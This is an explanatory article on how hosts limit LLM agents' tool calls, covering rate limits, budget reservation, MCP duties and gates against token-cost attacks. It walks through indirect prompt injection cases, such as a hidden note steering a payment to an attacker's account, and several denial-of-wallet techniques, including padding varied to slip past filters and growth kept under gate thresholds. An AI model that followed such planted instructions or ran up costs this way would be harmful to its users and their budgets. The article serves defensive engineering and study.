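# Content-level controls and volume limits on the tool calls of LLM agents

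## What a tool call is, and where it can be limited

A large language model (LLM) by itself only produces text. An LLM agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop and lets it use tools, which are functions that search the web, read a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or move money. A tool call is the model's structured request to run a named function with given inputs. An agent affects the outside world mainly through these calls, so a developer who wants to restrain it usually starts by limiting them.

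There are two broad ways to limit an agent's tool calls. A volume limit caps the number, rate, size or cost of the calls, regardless of their content. A content-level control depends on what a call sends, what it returns or what it may affect. For example, "at most twenty emails an hour" is a volume limit, and "no email to addresses outside the company" is a content-level control. The first rule does little against leaks, because one email is enough to leak a password. The second would still let a malfunctioning agent send a colleague ten thousand messages.

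### The agent loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own." The host does that. It is an ordinary program that runs the loop, executes the calls and decides what the model sees:

1. The host sends the model the user's request along with a description of every available tool: its name, what it does, and the arguments it takes. An argument is a value the model has to fill in, such as a recipient, an amount or a file path.
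2. The model answers in text, or it proposes one or more tool calls.
3. The host runs the calls.
4. The host adds each tool result (whatever the tool returned) to the model's context, which is the text the model works from, and the model continues from step 2.

The loop normally ends when the model replies without proposing a call.

Here is a call that pays a bill, followed by its result. The format comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), without the outer wrapping. The tool and the account are made up.

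```json
{ "name": "send_money",
  "arguments": { "recipient": "ACCOUNT-A", "amount": 100 } }
```

```json
{ "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Paid 100 dollars to ACCOUNT-A." } ],
  "isError": false }
```

When the model has written the first of these objects, no money has moved, and the host can still run the call, refuse it or ask the user. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a proposed defence for agents, the model reads its context at step *t* and proposes a set of calls *C*ₜ. A trusted controller lets a subset *E*ₜ of them run, and their results join the context for step *t* + 1. In these terms, a limit on calls is a rule for choosing *E*ₜ from *C*ₜ.

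A refusal usually goes back to the model as a tool result too, flagged as an error, and the model may well try again. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* states that Claude makes two or three corrected attempts after an invalid request, then apologizes to the user. A strict content-level control can therefore produce extra calls, which is one small reason to pair it with a volume limit.

Calls to some tools don't go through the developer's program. Anthropic runs web search and a few other tools on its own servers, and the developer can normally see those calls only after they have run. To limit them, the developer depends on whatever settings the provider offers.

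### Four places for a check

The earliest place to limit a tool call is before the host offers the tool. An agent that only summarises documents doesn't need a payment function, so the host can leave it off the list of tools. The descriptions on that list are also worth checking, because the model reads them and an outsider may have written them. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical hostile text in either a tool's description or its output and compared how often 13 models carried out the attacker's goal. Gemini-3-Flash did so in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, with 54.9% for the output and 6.8% for the description. A developer who screens only tool outputs would badly misjudge Gemini-3-Flash.

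The next place to limit a tool call is between its proposal and its execution. At that point the host has the tool's name and every argument, and nothing irreversible has happened. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, calls this the chokepoint, where a program can veto an action regardless of what the model has inferred. Requests for human approval also belong at this point.

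After the tool has run, the host can still hold its result back from the model. By then it is too late to undo the call (an email, for example, has already been sent), but the host can shorten a very large result or remove hostile instructions before they influence the model's next step.

Finally, a check can cover the whole session. It can look at total spending, the number of different recipients, or whether the agent read private files before it contacted an outside server. These depend on a series of calls, so the host can check them only if it keeps a record.

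Products combine these. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, for instance, specifies a layer between agents and tool servers that intercepts calls, scans responses, limits rates and checks for changes in tool definitions.

### What each kind of control needs to inspect

A volume limit needs a counter, a clock or a meter. It may use the tool's name and the caller's identity, so that searches and payments have separate quotas, but it does not depend on the meaning of the call. It therefore takes little compute and is predictable, and the wording of an email or web page cannot change the count.

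A content-level control reads the recipient, file path, web address or returned text and compares it with an allowlist (a list of permitted values, with everything else refused), the user's original request, or a record of where a value came from. This lets it stop a single harmful call, but it can also make mistakes in many more ways than a volume limit can, both by blocking harmless calls and by allowing harmful ones.

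Content-level controls and volume limits can overlap. Enforcing a cap on total dollars sent, for example, requires reading the amount from each call's arguments and keeping a running total.

Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool with both a volume limit and content-level controls. The setting `max_uses` limits the number of requests, and `allowed_domains` restricts which sites the model can reach. A further rule lets Claude fetch only web addresses that the user supplied or that an earlier search or fetch returned. This rule is meant to prevent exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. A web address can carry data, so an agent that fetches an attacker's address with a password added to the end leaks the password in one request, which even a `max_uses` of 1 would allow. Anthropic warns that some risk remains despite the rule, and suggests that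 developers worried about exfiltration consider using the two settings or turning the tool off.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* describes it as the de facto standard for business tools. In MCP, a server provides the tools, and a client on the agent's side calls them.

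The current revision of the Model Context Protocol, dated July 28, 2026, includes both content-level controls and volume limits. Servers "must" validate all tool inputs, implement proper access controls, rate limit tool invocations and sanitize outputs. The rate limit is a volume limit, and the rest are content-level controls. Clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the user a call's inputs before sending it, check results before the model reads them, set timeouts and keep logs. In technical standards, "must" means an absolute requirement, while "should" allows exceptions. The requirements don't specify a rate, and they leave implementers to decide what counts as "proper" access control.

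I̶t matters which side carries which duty.

 A payment server can confirm that an account number is well formed and that the caller may use the tool. It receives the call, though, and generally not the conversation behind it, so it cannot tell whether this is the account the user meant. The host can, and there the specification only says "should". (A server does have one way round this: it can answer a call with a request for more input and have the user confirm the details.)

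The 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol makes tool calls easier to count. Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in an HTTP header, one of the labelled lines that precede a message's body (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A rate limiter can therefore count calls per tool without opening the body. Arguments such as the recipient and the amount appear only in the body unless the server's developer marks them to be copied into a header, which the specification advises against for sensitive values.

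The second change makes it harder for a server to keep a running total across calls. The protocol no longer has sessions, so the server cannot rely on the connection to link one call to the next. It has to tie the total to something else, such as the authenticated caller or an identifier that the model passes back with each call.

### Indirect prompt injection

Loops and runaway bills can happen without an attacker, but many content-level controls exist because of indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, email or file. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and showed that web page text invisible to the human reader could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat. In Shaw's example, a user asks an agent to check a list of vendors against a database. A hidden comment in the list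 tells the agent to email the vendors' bank details to an outside address, and the user sees only a completed checklist.

Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Developers largely fixed it by sending the application's command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database never executes the input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that LLMs offer no such separation. Instructions and data reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it.

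Developers label which text comes from the user and which comes from a tool, and they train models to respect the labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a text can override its label. They built probes that use a model's internal activity to measure which source it attributes a passage to. Text that sounded like a user registered as the user's even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

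Screening tool results for planted instructions helps, but David C advises relying more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do after such instructions mislead the model.

### The same payment to a different account

Li and colleagues give an example that separates the two kinds of control. A user asks an agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a bill. The agent opens the bill, finds account A and proposes the payment. Suppose the agent also reads a message from an attacker asking for the same payment to account B, and the model complies.

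The two payments differ only in their recipient, so a counter registers one payment in each case. A rate limit allows both, and so does a spending cap of 100 dollars. A list of permitted tools also allows both, because the user's task requires the payment tool.

Li and colleagues call this attack within-tool hijacking. It leaves the expected tool in place and changes one of its arguments. If a user instead asks for a summary of a Slack conversation and a planted message gets the agent to email a private document to a stranger, the unexpected use of the email tool reveals the attack. In the bill example, account B may be a valid account, but it came from the wrong source, so a check has to compare the recipient with the bill the user pointed to.

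### Measuring attacks and lost work

Tests of these defences often measure both the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes with the defence in place. Neither measure means much alone, since an agent that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of zero but can't complete tasks that require tools.

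*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that measures both. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank, with 97 user tasks in total. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, and the benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The bank has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 629. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). In one of the bank's pairs, the user task is to pay a bill from a file and the injection task is to send the attacker as much money as possible.

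The attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. After each run, fixed code inspects the simulated world to see whether the user's task got done and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using an LLM as the judge, since an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report three figures:

- Benign utility is the fraction of user tasks the agent solves with no attack present.
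- Utility under attack is the fraction of pairs in which the agent solves the user's task and does nothing harmful on the side.
- Targeted attack success rate is the fraction of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

In 17% of the original pairs, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack, as in the bill example.

Such cases can distort measurements of attack success as well as weaken the defence. Shaw re-scored 258 recorded attack runs from a different test suite in two ways. Counting an attack as successful whenever the agent used the attacker's target tool gave a success rate of 21.7%. Checking the arguments too lowered it to 1.2%. In most of the runs that the first method counted as successful attacks, the agent had used the tool for the user's own task.

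The number of attempts matters just as much. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. A 2% success rate after 15 attempts is a far better result than 2% per attempt, which would give about 26% after 15 independent attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁵). Neither Gray Swan figure can be compared directly with an AgentDojo score based on one attack per pair.

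## How volume limits work

A volume limit can cap total tool calls, simultaneous calls, tokens or dollars, and it can apply per task, per minute or per month.

### Caps on steps and calls

The simplest volume limit caps the number of tool calls in a single run. The host sets a counter to zero when the run starts, adds one before each call, and stops the agent at the cap. Microsoft's *Rate Limiting*, a tutorial on writing policies for agents, has an example with `max_tool_calls: 3`, in which the first three calls run and the program refuses the rest. The developer's own program has to read this setting and count the calls, because the policy software does not enforce it. Adding the line to the policy file does not limit calls by itself.

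Agent frameworks, the libraries that supply the agent loop, often cap steps or turns rather than tool calls. The setting is `recursion_limit` in LangGraph, `max_iter` in CrewAI and `max_turns` in AutoGen. A model can propose several calls in one turn, so a cap of 10 turns allows 200 calls if the model proposes 20 per turn.

A step cap does not keep spending within a budget either. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) ran the same retry loop under these three settings with a budget of about half a cent, and on Anthropic's model the overshoot reached 1,395% of the budget. The settings count steps rather than money, but Khan included them because developers rely on them to control costs.

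When an agent reaches its cap, the host should normally end the run instead of returning an error, because the developer pays for another model response each time the agent retries, even though no tool runs.

### Limits per minute or per hour

An agent that works all day needs a limit on its call rate rather than on its total calls. The limits below are all nominally about 60 calls an hour, but they allow different numbers in practice.

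| Limit | What the host stores | Most calls in any 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 60 per hour | a count and the window's start time | 120 |
| Rolling window, 60 per hour | the time of each recent call | 60 |
| Token bucket, size 5, refilled at 1 per minute | a number of permits and a time | 65 |

A fixed window divides time into equal periods and resets the counter at the start of each. If the limit is 60 calls an hour, an agent can make 60 calls at 12:59 and another 60 at 13:00, which is twice the limit within about a minute. A rolling (or sliding) window prevents this. The host stores the time of every call it allows, discards times more than an hour old, and counts the rest against the limit.

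Rolling windows need more memory than fixed windows or token buckets. In *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*, Guan (2026) calculates that a service with a million users and a limit of 100 requests each needs 800 megabytes for rolling windows, compared with 16 megabytes for either alternative.

A token bucket holds permits. (The "tokens" in its name have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads.) The bucket starts full with *B* permits and refills at a rate *r*, and each call uses one:

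```
permits = min(B, permits + r * time_since_last_check)
if permits >= 1:
    permits = permits - 1
    allow the call
else:
    refuse it
```

At the start of any period *T*, the bucket holds at most *B* permits, and at most *rT* more arrive before the period ends. Therefore:

calls in period *T* ≤ *B* + *rT*

With *B* = 5 and *r* = 1 per minute, an agent can make at most 5 + 60 = 65 calls in an hour. It can make five calls in a burst, which suits a task that starts with several quick searches, but then it has to slow down to one call per minute.

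Over a full day, the same bucket allows 5 + 1,440 = 1,445 calls, so it slows a runaway loop but doesn't stop it. Microsoft suggests combining a bucket with a cap on the total number of calls.

A rolling window is stricter than a bucket of the same nominal rate. If a provider allows *L* tokens of text a minute and enforces this with a bucket of size *L*, the bucket can pass 2*L* in one minute, by the formula above. *Planning Ahead Under Rate Limits* (2026), a paper on scheduling many agents at once, proves that this bucket will never refuse a client that never sends more than *L* in any 60 seconds. If a refusal did happen, *t* seconds after the bucket was last full, the client must have sent more than *L*(1 + *t*/60) since that moment. But at most 1 + *t*/60 one-minute windows are enough to cover the period, and each carries at most *L*, so the client cannot have sent that much.

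A concurrency cap limits how many calls run at the same time. It protects a database or model server from long calls, which count the same as short ones under a request limit. On its own, it only weakly limits the total number of calls. With a cap of five and calls that take a tenth of a second, an agent can make 180,000 calls an hour.

### Budget overruns in practice

Khan also compiled a catalogue of 63 confirmed incidents, from 2023 to April 2026, in which LLM agents ran up unintended costs. Another 47 entries record missing budget features, requests for them, or borderline cases. Khan searched the public issue trackers of 21 GitHub projects, each with at least 1,000 stars, for terms such as "runaway", "infinite loop" and "token limit".

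One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries.

A second person classified the entries independently and mostly agreed with Khan on their type (Cohen's κ = 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two agreed much less on the causes (κ = 0.44), so the count of retry loops is rough.

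Khan's catalogue shows that overruns recur across independently built projects, but not how common they are, because Khan chose projects partly for having reports of overruns and the catalogue includes no closed products. Khan then checked 20 popular projects without filtering for budget problems and found qualifying reports in 12, though only one person classified these reports.

### Why a budget must reserve before it spends

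The cost of a model response depends on its length, which the host doesn't know until the model has finished. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1.00 and has spent $0.95. A check of past spending lets the next call through, and if that call costs $0.20, the total reaches $1.15. To stay within the budget, the host has to set money aside first:

1. It works out the most the call could cost from the length of the input, the maximum length of the output and the prices.
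2. It refuses the call if that amount exceeds what is left. Otherwise it reserves the amount.
3. It makes the call.
4. It looks up the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget.

In the example, the host would refuse the call at step 2. If the host never lets settled costs plus open reservations exceed the budget, and no call costs more than its reservation, total spending can't exceed the budget.

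Step 4 applies to failures too. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposed defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, charges for the tokens a model used whether or not the task succeeded. A call that was sent but got no response is harder to settle. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime that manages agents somewhat as an operating system manages programs. The runtime marks the outcome of such a call as unknown, and may neither assume that nothing happened nor blindly repeat the call. For a budget, it is safest to keep the money reserved until the provider's records show what happened.

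Many tools check the budget only after the money is spent. Khan ran a retry loop with a two-cent budget 30 times under each of six systems. Five of them overspent every time, including two that track dollars but check after each call. Khan's own system, which reserves money before each call, never overspent. Khan set the model's randomness to zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and are weak evidence of how often overspending would happen elsewhere. Another 160 runs with varied randomness are better evidence for reserving, because Khan's system neither overspent nor wrongly refused a call in any of them.

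Longer delays between checks allow larger overruns. *Tokenomics at scale*, from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services, describes how the software company Jamf enforces daily spending limits on its engineers' use of AI models. A program adds up the day's costs from usage logs every 15 minutes, so an agent that spends $4 a minute could go about $60 over its limit between checks.

The drawback of reserving first is that the estimate has to be high enough for nearly every call. Khan's default method reserved 6.2 times the actual cost on average, with a median of 2.5. In one test with a five-cent budget, it completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending only 4.04 cents. Tasks cost under a fifth of a cent on average, but the host had to reserve about one cent for the next one. Asking the provider for an exact count of the input tokens lowers the reservation to 1.0 to 1.1 times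 the actual cost, but adds roughly one to two seconds per call.

The guarantee also requires the provider to respect the maximum output length, report usage truthfully and keep its prices steady. According to Khan, reasoning models break the first condition, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover. This is a large exception, because Khan's examples include OpenAI's o-series, DeepSeek-R1 and Anthropic's models with extended thinking. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own limits on reasoning as the main control and the reservation as a backup.

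A token budget can also miss the cost of the tools. A database query may run for an hour without using any model tokens. *Bounded Autonomy* therefore sets separate limits on the number of tool calls, how long they take and how much they return. (Attackers can exploit gaps in such accounting to run up a victim's bill.)

### Sub-agents that share a budget

An agent may start sub-agents that work on parts of a task in parallel, and these can overspend a shared budget even when each one checks it first. Khan tested this with three sub-agents that shared a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, so the budget covered two calls but not three. In the version without a lock, each sub-agent checked the shared counter, made its call and then recorded the cost. In all 30 runs, all three sub-agents checked the counter before any had recorded a cost, so they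 all made their calls and spent 69 units in total.

Four more careful versions did not overspend in any of the 30 runs. One used a lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the budget and reserve from it. The first sub-agent reserved 31 units, and the host refused the other two because a second reservation would have brought the total to 62. These runs were also nearly identical, so they show how the error arises rather than how often it occurs.

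Rate limiters have the same problem when many servers share one counter. Guan solves this by having the shared database delete old entries, count the rest and add the new one in a single operation that no other request can interrupt.

*Global Coherence* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, proves that sub-agents cannot protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending, however much it checks. For example, two agents sharing a budget of 10 can each validly spend 6, for a total of 12. The paper proposes either a central ledger that checks the total or a separate quota for each agent, with the quotas adding up to the budget.

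Quotas need less coordination, but one agent cannot use what another has left over. When Khan split the 60 units evenly among three sub-agents, each got 20, less than the 31 it needed to reserve, so none could start. With 100 units, all three finished.

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) presents a Python library that splits budgets this way. A budget can cover tokens, tool calls and dollars. When an agent hands work to another, the library deducts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's budget, so the two can't both spend it. An agent with a limit also can't create an agent without one.

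Even this simple arithmetic can go wrong. Version 0.0.3 of the library accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 10 calls left could hand over −5 calls and end up with 15. Version 0.0.4 fixed the error.

Khan's system is written in Rust, and code that copies a budget, or uses it again after splitting it, does not compile. This check helps only when several agents share a budget. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well.

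### Limits in current products

AWS added rate limits to its AgentCore gateway, a service that stands between agents and the tools and models they use, on August 6, 2026, as Kamino (2026) reports in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway*. AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* describes three kinds:

- Request limits cap requests per second or per minute.
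- Token limits cap tokens per minute and apply only to models. The gateway deducts an estimate before the call and corrects it afterwards.
- Connection limits cap how many requests are open at once, so a response that streams for 100 seconds takes up a place for all of that time.

A limit can apply to a user, a group, a tool or a combination of these, and a request has to pass every limit that covers it. In AWS's example, a group may make 100 requests a minute in total and each user in it may make 20, so no single user can use up the group's allowance. A limit of zero blocks the caller.

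If an agent signs in to the gateway with its own identity instead of its user's, the limits on individual users don't apply to it, and the developer has to add one for the agent. The gateway checks rate limits before access rules, so requests that the access rules will refuse still count towards the limit and can use up an allowance that legitimate callers share. AWS suggests setting a limit of zero for callers who have no access.

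Microsoft offers similar limits on queries and tokens per minute in its Azure Databricks gateway.

These limits apply per second or per minute, and none of them caps a monthly bill. On December 1, 2026, AWS announced dollar limits for each user and group in a separate product, Amazon Bedrock Gateway (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). Access to the gateway is still restricted, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). Once a user reaches the limit, the gateway blocks requests before they reach a model, and each response shows how much of the budget is left. The limit covers spending on models, so it wouldn't restrict what an agent pays out through a banking tool.

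### The case for volume limits

Volume limits use little memory and computing time. Guan calculated that a token bucket takes 16 bytes per user, and Khan measured less than 200 nanoseconds for each budget operation.

Volume limits require no judgement about meaning, so they hold whatever the model tries to do. A planted instruction may lead a model to try to email 10,000 customers, but if the host enforces a limit of 20 emails an hour, the agent can still send only 20 in that hour. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* argues for "a ceiling that holds regardless of how an agent behaves."

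AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* includes a list of common mistakes, one of which is treating rate limits only as a cost control. A runaway loop, or an injection that triggers mass tool calls, could then damage other systems before anyone can respond. A developer who also treats rate limits as a security control would set them differently. Deleting a file costs almost nothing, so a cost control might allow thousands of deletions an hour, while a security control would allow only as many as the team could restore.

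By default, AWS's gateway lets a request through if the rate limiting service is unavailable or the gateway can't identify the caller. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* therefore warns developers not to rely solely on these limits as a security boundary. The default makes sense for managing traffic, because a brief outage of the counter shouldn't stop everyone's work. If an agent can delete files or send money, a developer can add a second counter in the host and have the host refuse calls whenever it can't read the count.

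Even a volume limit that never fails doesn't determine whether a particular call should happen. In Agent libOS, an operation has to meet several conditions, including permission for the resource, approval by a policy or a person, and enough budget. Zhang writes that "a budget does not authorize the operation it measures." An agent with 15 emails left in its hourly quota still needs permission to write to a given address.

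## Tool results that pass content checks but run up costs

A tool result can have the right format, answer the question and contain nothing harmful, and still cost the victim a lot of money. The host keeps the result in the model's context, and the model's provider charges for it again every time the model reads that context. An attack that aims to run up the victim's bill is called denial of wallet, a term from cloud computing, where an attacker can trigger work that a customer pays for by use. Against an agent, an attacker can make tool results longer and give the agent reasons to keep requesting more.

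### Paying for the same result at every step

A model retains no information between requests, so the host usually sends the whole history each time. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, each request from the company's coding agent contains the standing instructions, every earlier message and every earlier tool result, with the newest material at the end.

Suppose the first request is *P* tokens long and each tool result adds *T*. The model reads *P* tokens in its first call, *P* + *T* in its second, and *P* + (*n* − 1)*T* in its *n*th. Over *N* model calls, the total input is:

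*N*·*P* + (0 + 1 + … + (*N* − 1))·*T* = *N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

With *P* = *T* = 1,000 tokens, 10 calls cost 10,000 + 45,000 = 55,000 tokens, and 20 calls cost 20,000 + 190,000 = 210,000. Doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input. (The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which also accumulate.)

Even one oversized result is expensive if it comes early. If the first result of a 20-call session contains an extra 10,000 tokens, the model reads those tokens again in all 19 later calls, which adds 190,000 tokens to the total.

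Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Billable State* with an agent that searched a three-page document. They added 400 tokens of padding after the real content of a result. Padding only the first result made each of the model's three later inputs about 400 tokens longer than in a normal session. Padding every result made the excess grow from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens. The excess disappeared when the host removed the padding before the next call. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions, so the answer gave the user no sign of a problem. The test used one task and one model, and two sessions had unusable token counts, but the pattern matches the formula.

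With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the start of a request and charges less when the next request starts the same way. According to Anthropic's *Manage tool context*, this lowers the price of the tokens but not their number. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 20-call session above costs the same as 39,000 full-price tokens, and the 10-call session the same as 14,500 (ignoring any charge for storing them). The cost still rises faster than the number of calls, but much less steeply than without caching.

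### Attacks through an approved tool

In the main attack that Zhang and colleagues study, the developer has already approved a remote document service, and an attacker gains control of what it returns. The attacker can't change the user's task, the tool's name or description, or the host's settings, and doesn't have the victim's account keys. A list of approved tools doesn't stop this attack, because the compromised tool is on the list. In one example, the agent searches for a breach report and gets a page with a note that 200 partial matches continue on page 2. The agent requests page 2, and page 1 stays in its context.

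Zhang and colleagues did not estimate how often attackers gain this kind of control. Their experiments measure the damage that follows.

An attacker can raise the bill by lengthening the results, by getting the model to write more, or by prolonging the session. The study tried six attacks:

- repeating a block of padding with a request for another call
- varying the format and length of the padding, to get past filters that look for repetition
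- keeping the first results small and enlarging the later ones
- enlarging the results on a fixed schedule, while reporting that confidence is still too low and asking for the next page
- asking the model for long analyses and summaries, since output tokens often cost more than input tokens
- sending the agent back and forth between several tools on the attacker's server (this version also changed the tools' descriptions, so it needs more access than the others)

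### How large the bills get

The core experiment had 243 runs on six model families. Zhang and colleagues measured amplification by dividing the whole session's input tokens by those of the first model call. The highest value was 14,293, for repeated padding on Mistral Large.

That number overstates the attack's effect. The first call was tiny, so harmless sessions also had high amplification, with medians of about 24 to 55 in five of the six families. On Mistral Large, the median was 4,337 for repeated padding, about 180 times the median of 24 for harmless sessions. On Llama 3.3 70B, the same attack had a slightly lower median than harmless sessions because every attacked run ended within two turns. These comparisons are rough because the harmless sessions also had a different user task. Several of the models are old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, and a newer model might respond differently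 to endless requests for another page.

Of 69 attack sessions with known prices, 51 cost more than 10 cents, while the most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents. The median attack session cost 72 cents and the most expensive cost $3.40. At the median cost for each type, an agent that runs 1,000 sessions a day would cost about $715 a day if every session were an attack and $14 if all were harmless. These figures use list prices with no discount for caching.

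Most of the damage depends on making the agent take more turns. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, amplification rose with the average number of turns (ρ = 0.79, where 1 is a perfect rank correlation). In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues fixed both attacked and harmless sessions at four turns and included the caching discount when calculating cost. Under those conditions, repeated padding raised the cost by only 25% on one provider and 31% on another.

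### Why content checks miss these attacks

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, built a tool server that withholds its answer until the agent has sent it several long lists of numbers. This multiplied the number of tokens the model wrote by up to 658. The attack worked and the agent still completed the user's task in 76% to 96% of queries, depending on the model and benchmark. Two safety classifiers were given the full record of each session but flagged less than 3% of the attacks, because they check for unsafe content and the lists of numbers contained none.

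In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 tools whose descriptions and results direct the agent from one to the next and back. Token use in a coding agent rose up to 142-fold. Some of these results contain commands to call another tool "NOW", which a filter for planted instructions might catch.

*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which such a filter would find little to flag. The attacker is a customer of a company that offers an agent by subscription, so the company pays for the extra work. The customer supplies a tool that reports whether a staff directory has finished synchronizing, and asks the agent to confirm that it has finished before stopping. While other updates keep arriving, the tool correctly reports that synchronization is pending, and the agent checks again. In one task, the number of calls rose from 5 to 200,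 the test's limit.

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a malicious add-on in a working installation of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent. Input tokens rose by a factor of 2.7 to 16.4. These ratios are smaller partly because a normal request already used 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. The studies count different tokens against different baselines, so their ratios can't be used to rank the attacks.

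Figures from Dong and colleagues also show that caching helps some models more than others. In their most demanding test, uncached input rose about 16-fold on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only about 1.5-fold on DeepSeek V4 Flash and 1.6-fold on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where most of the extra input came from the cache.

### Four gates before the next model call

Zhang and colleagues propose that the host check four quantities before it sends the history back to the model. If any of them is too high, the host makes no further call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings, and these are the moderate ones:

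| Gate | Limit |
|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth since the last call | 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if the growth is also above 2,000 tokens |
| Number of calls | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 calls per turn and 15 calls in total |
| Spend | $0.10 per session |

The gates stopped all 41 replayed attacks at every setting, and the growth gate acted first in 40 of them. A recorded attacker can't adapt, but the gates also stopped 23 of 25 attacks in live sessions. The provider's limit on request size stopped the other two.

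The growth gate raised 2 false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. Both runs had very small first prompts, which made it easy to exceed the ratio.

A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens did nearly as well. It stopped the six types of attack with no false alarms in the same 1,050 runs, but on average it acted only at turn 4.7, after 26% of the full cost. A version of the growth gate adjusted to avoid the two false alarms acted at turn 2.3, after 5%. Measuring growth therefore helps mainly by stopping attacks earlier.

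A developer can't simply copy these numbers, because the harmless runs had at most eight turns and many working agents have much larger prompts. Anthropic's *Context editing*, for example, describes a feature that by default starts deleting old tool results only when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, five times the ceiling in the study.

An attacker who knows the limits can also stay below some of them. For example, adding 1,900 tokens at every step never triggers the growth gate at its moderate limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed seven test attacks around the moderate limits, which together triggered all four gates. The most expensive attack cost $0.105, slightly over the budget, because the spend gate adds up the cost after each call instead of reserving it first.

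### Fixed caps interrupt long tasks

The moderate cap of five tool-using turns in a row interrupted all 60 of the study's long legitimate workflows, which included debugging, reconciling data and reviewing policies. This was bound to happen because the workflows had 8 to 12 steps. Even the relaxed cap of ten turns would have been too low for the longest ones.

Zhang and colleagues then tied the cap to context growth, so that it allows a long series of tool calls if the context isn't growing abnormally. The new cap interrupted none of the 60 workflows, which was to be expected because the researchers had used the same workflows to design it. The four gates together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. In a better test on 12 new workflows, the gates interrupted none and the agent completed 9.

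Loosening the limit on calls would probably weaken protection against slow attacks, which might continue until they reached the size or spend gate. The fixed limit was the first gate to stop four of the seven specially designed attacks, all of which kept growth low. The lost protection can't be measured from the 41 recordings, because the limit on calls was never the first gate to stop any of them.

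The spend gate also hurts long tasks. Its $0.10 limit stopped 7 of the 60 workflows. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the limit to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones. The host has to verify each milestone itself, or an attacker could raise the limit by falsely reporting progress. The agent completed 22 of 24 further workflows with the rising limit and 13 with the fixed one.

But the rising limit also allowed up to 60% more spending. The fixed limit cut off nine sessions that had each passed nine of their ten milestones. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have worked just as well and would have been simpler to build.

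### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

The host can also make a long session cheaper without stopping it. If the host keeps only the last three tool results, each call has at most *P* + 3*T* input tokens, and the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of calls. In the earlier example, 20 calls would then use 74,000 input tokens instead of 210,000.

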